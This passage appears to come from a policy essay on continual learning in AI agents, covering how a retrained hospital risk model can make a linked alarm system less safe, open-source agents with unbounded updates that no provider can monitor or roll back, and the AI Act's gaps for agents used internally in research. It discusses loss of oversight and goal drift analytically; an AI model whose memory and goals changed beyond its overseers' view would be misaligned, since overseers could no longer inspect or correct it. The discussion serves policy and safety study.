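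Even a well-tested change can cause trouble elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient. After the operation, a second system uses this estimate to set its alarm limits, which are looser for low-risk patients so that nurses get fewer false alarms. The supplier of the first system then retrains it under an approved plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

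Suppose the update moves an 80-year-old patient from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. The alarm system, which its supplier tested with the old groups, now waits longer before it alerts a nurse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification by itself, but the combination may have become less safe. Agents that share memories could affect one another in the same way, so a plan for one agent should also cover the systems that use what it produces.

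### Open-weight rivals and agents kept inside the company

Laws and contracts have less influence on software that anyone can download and change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that once continual learning is common, someone will release open-source agents with unbounded updates. A user could run such an agent on a private server, where no provider could monitor its memory or undo an update.

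Open agents without limits on their learning would put pressure on companies that sell closed models. The post considers it somewhat unlikely that these companies would release agents with opaque, unbounded learning to the public without that pressure, especially if readable alternatives could do most office jobs. If the open agents were only slightly better, a company could point to its own product's security and support for audits, but if they were much better, it might lose its customers unless it removed its limits too. So improving bounded and readable methods also reduces the pressure to abandon them.

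In the post's scenario, companies keep unbounded agents for internal use and sell tested snapshots. This assumes that open-source rivals put no competitive pressure on them and that regulators accept a large gap between what a company uses and what it sells. The post leaves open whether the main danger will come from internal or public use.

Rules that apply only to public products could encourage companies to keep such agents internal. The AI Act partly avoids this because it also covers high-risk systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But the Act does not list AI research as a high-risk purpose, and it exempts much research and development done before a product reaches the market. An agent that spends a year helping to design its successor might therefore never need a conformity assessment, even if it learned without any limits.

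For agents used inside the company, developers would need their own reasons to choose the safer design. Engineers also need to find out why an agent has started to make mistakes, and a company that relies on an agent to build its next model has a lot to lose if the agent's goals change. But staff may accept an opaque memory more readily than customers would if it speeds up their research. One survey respondent suspects that agents used inside AI companies may already share much of what they learn through code and skill files. If so, continual learning is closer than many people assume, but employees can still open and read those files.
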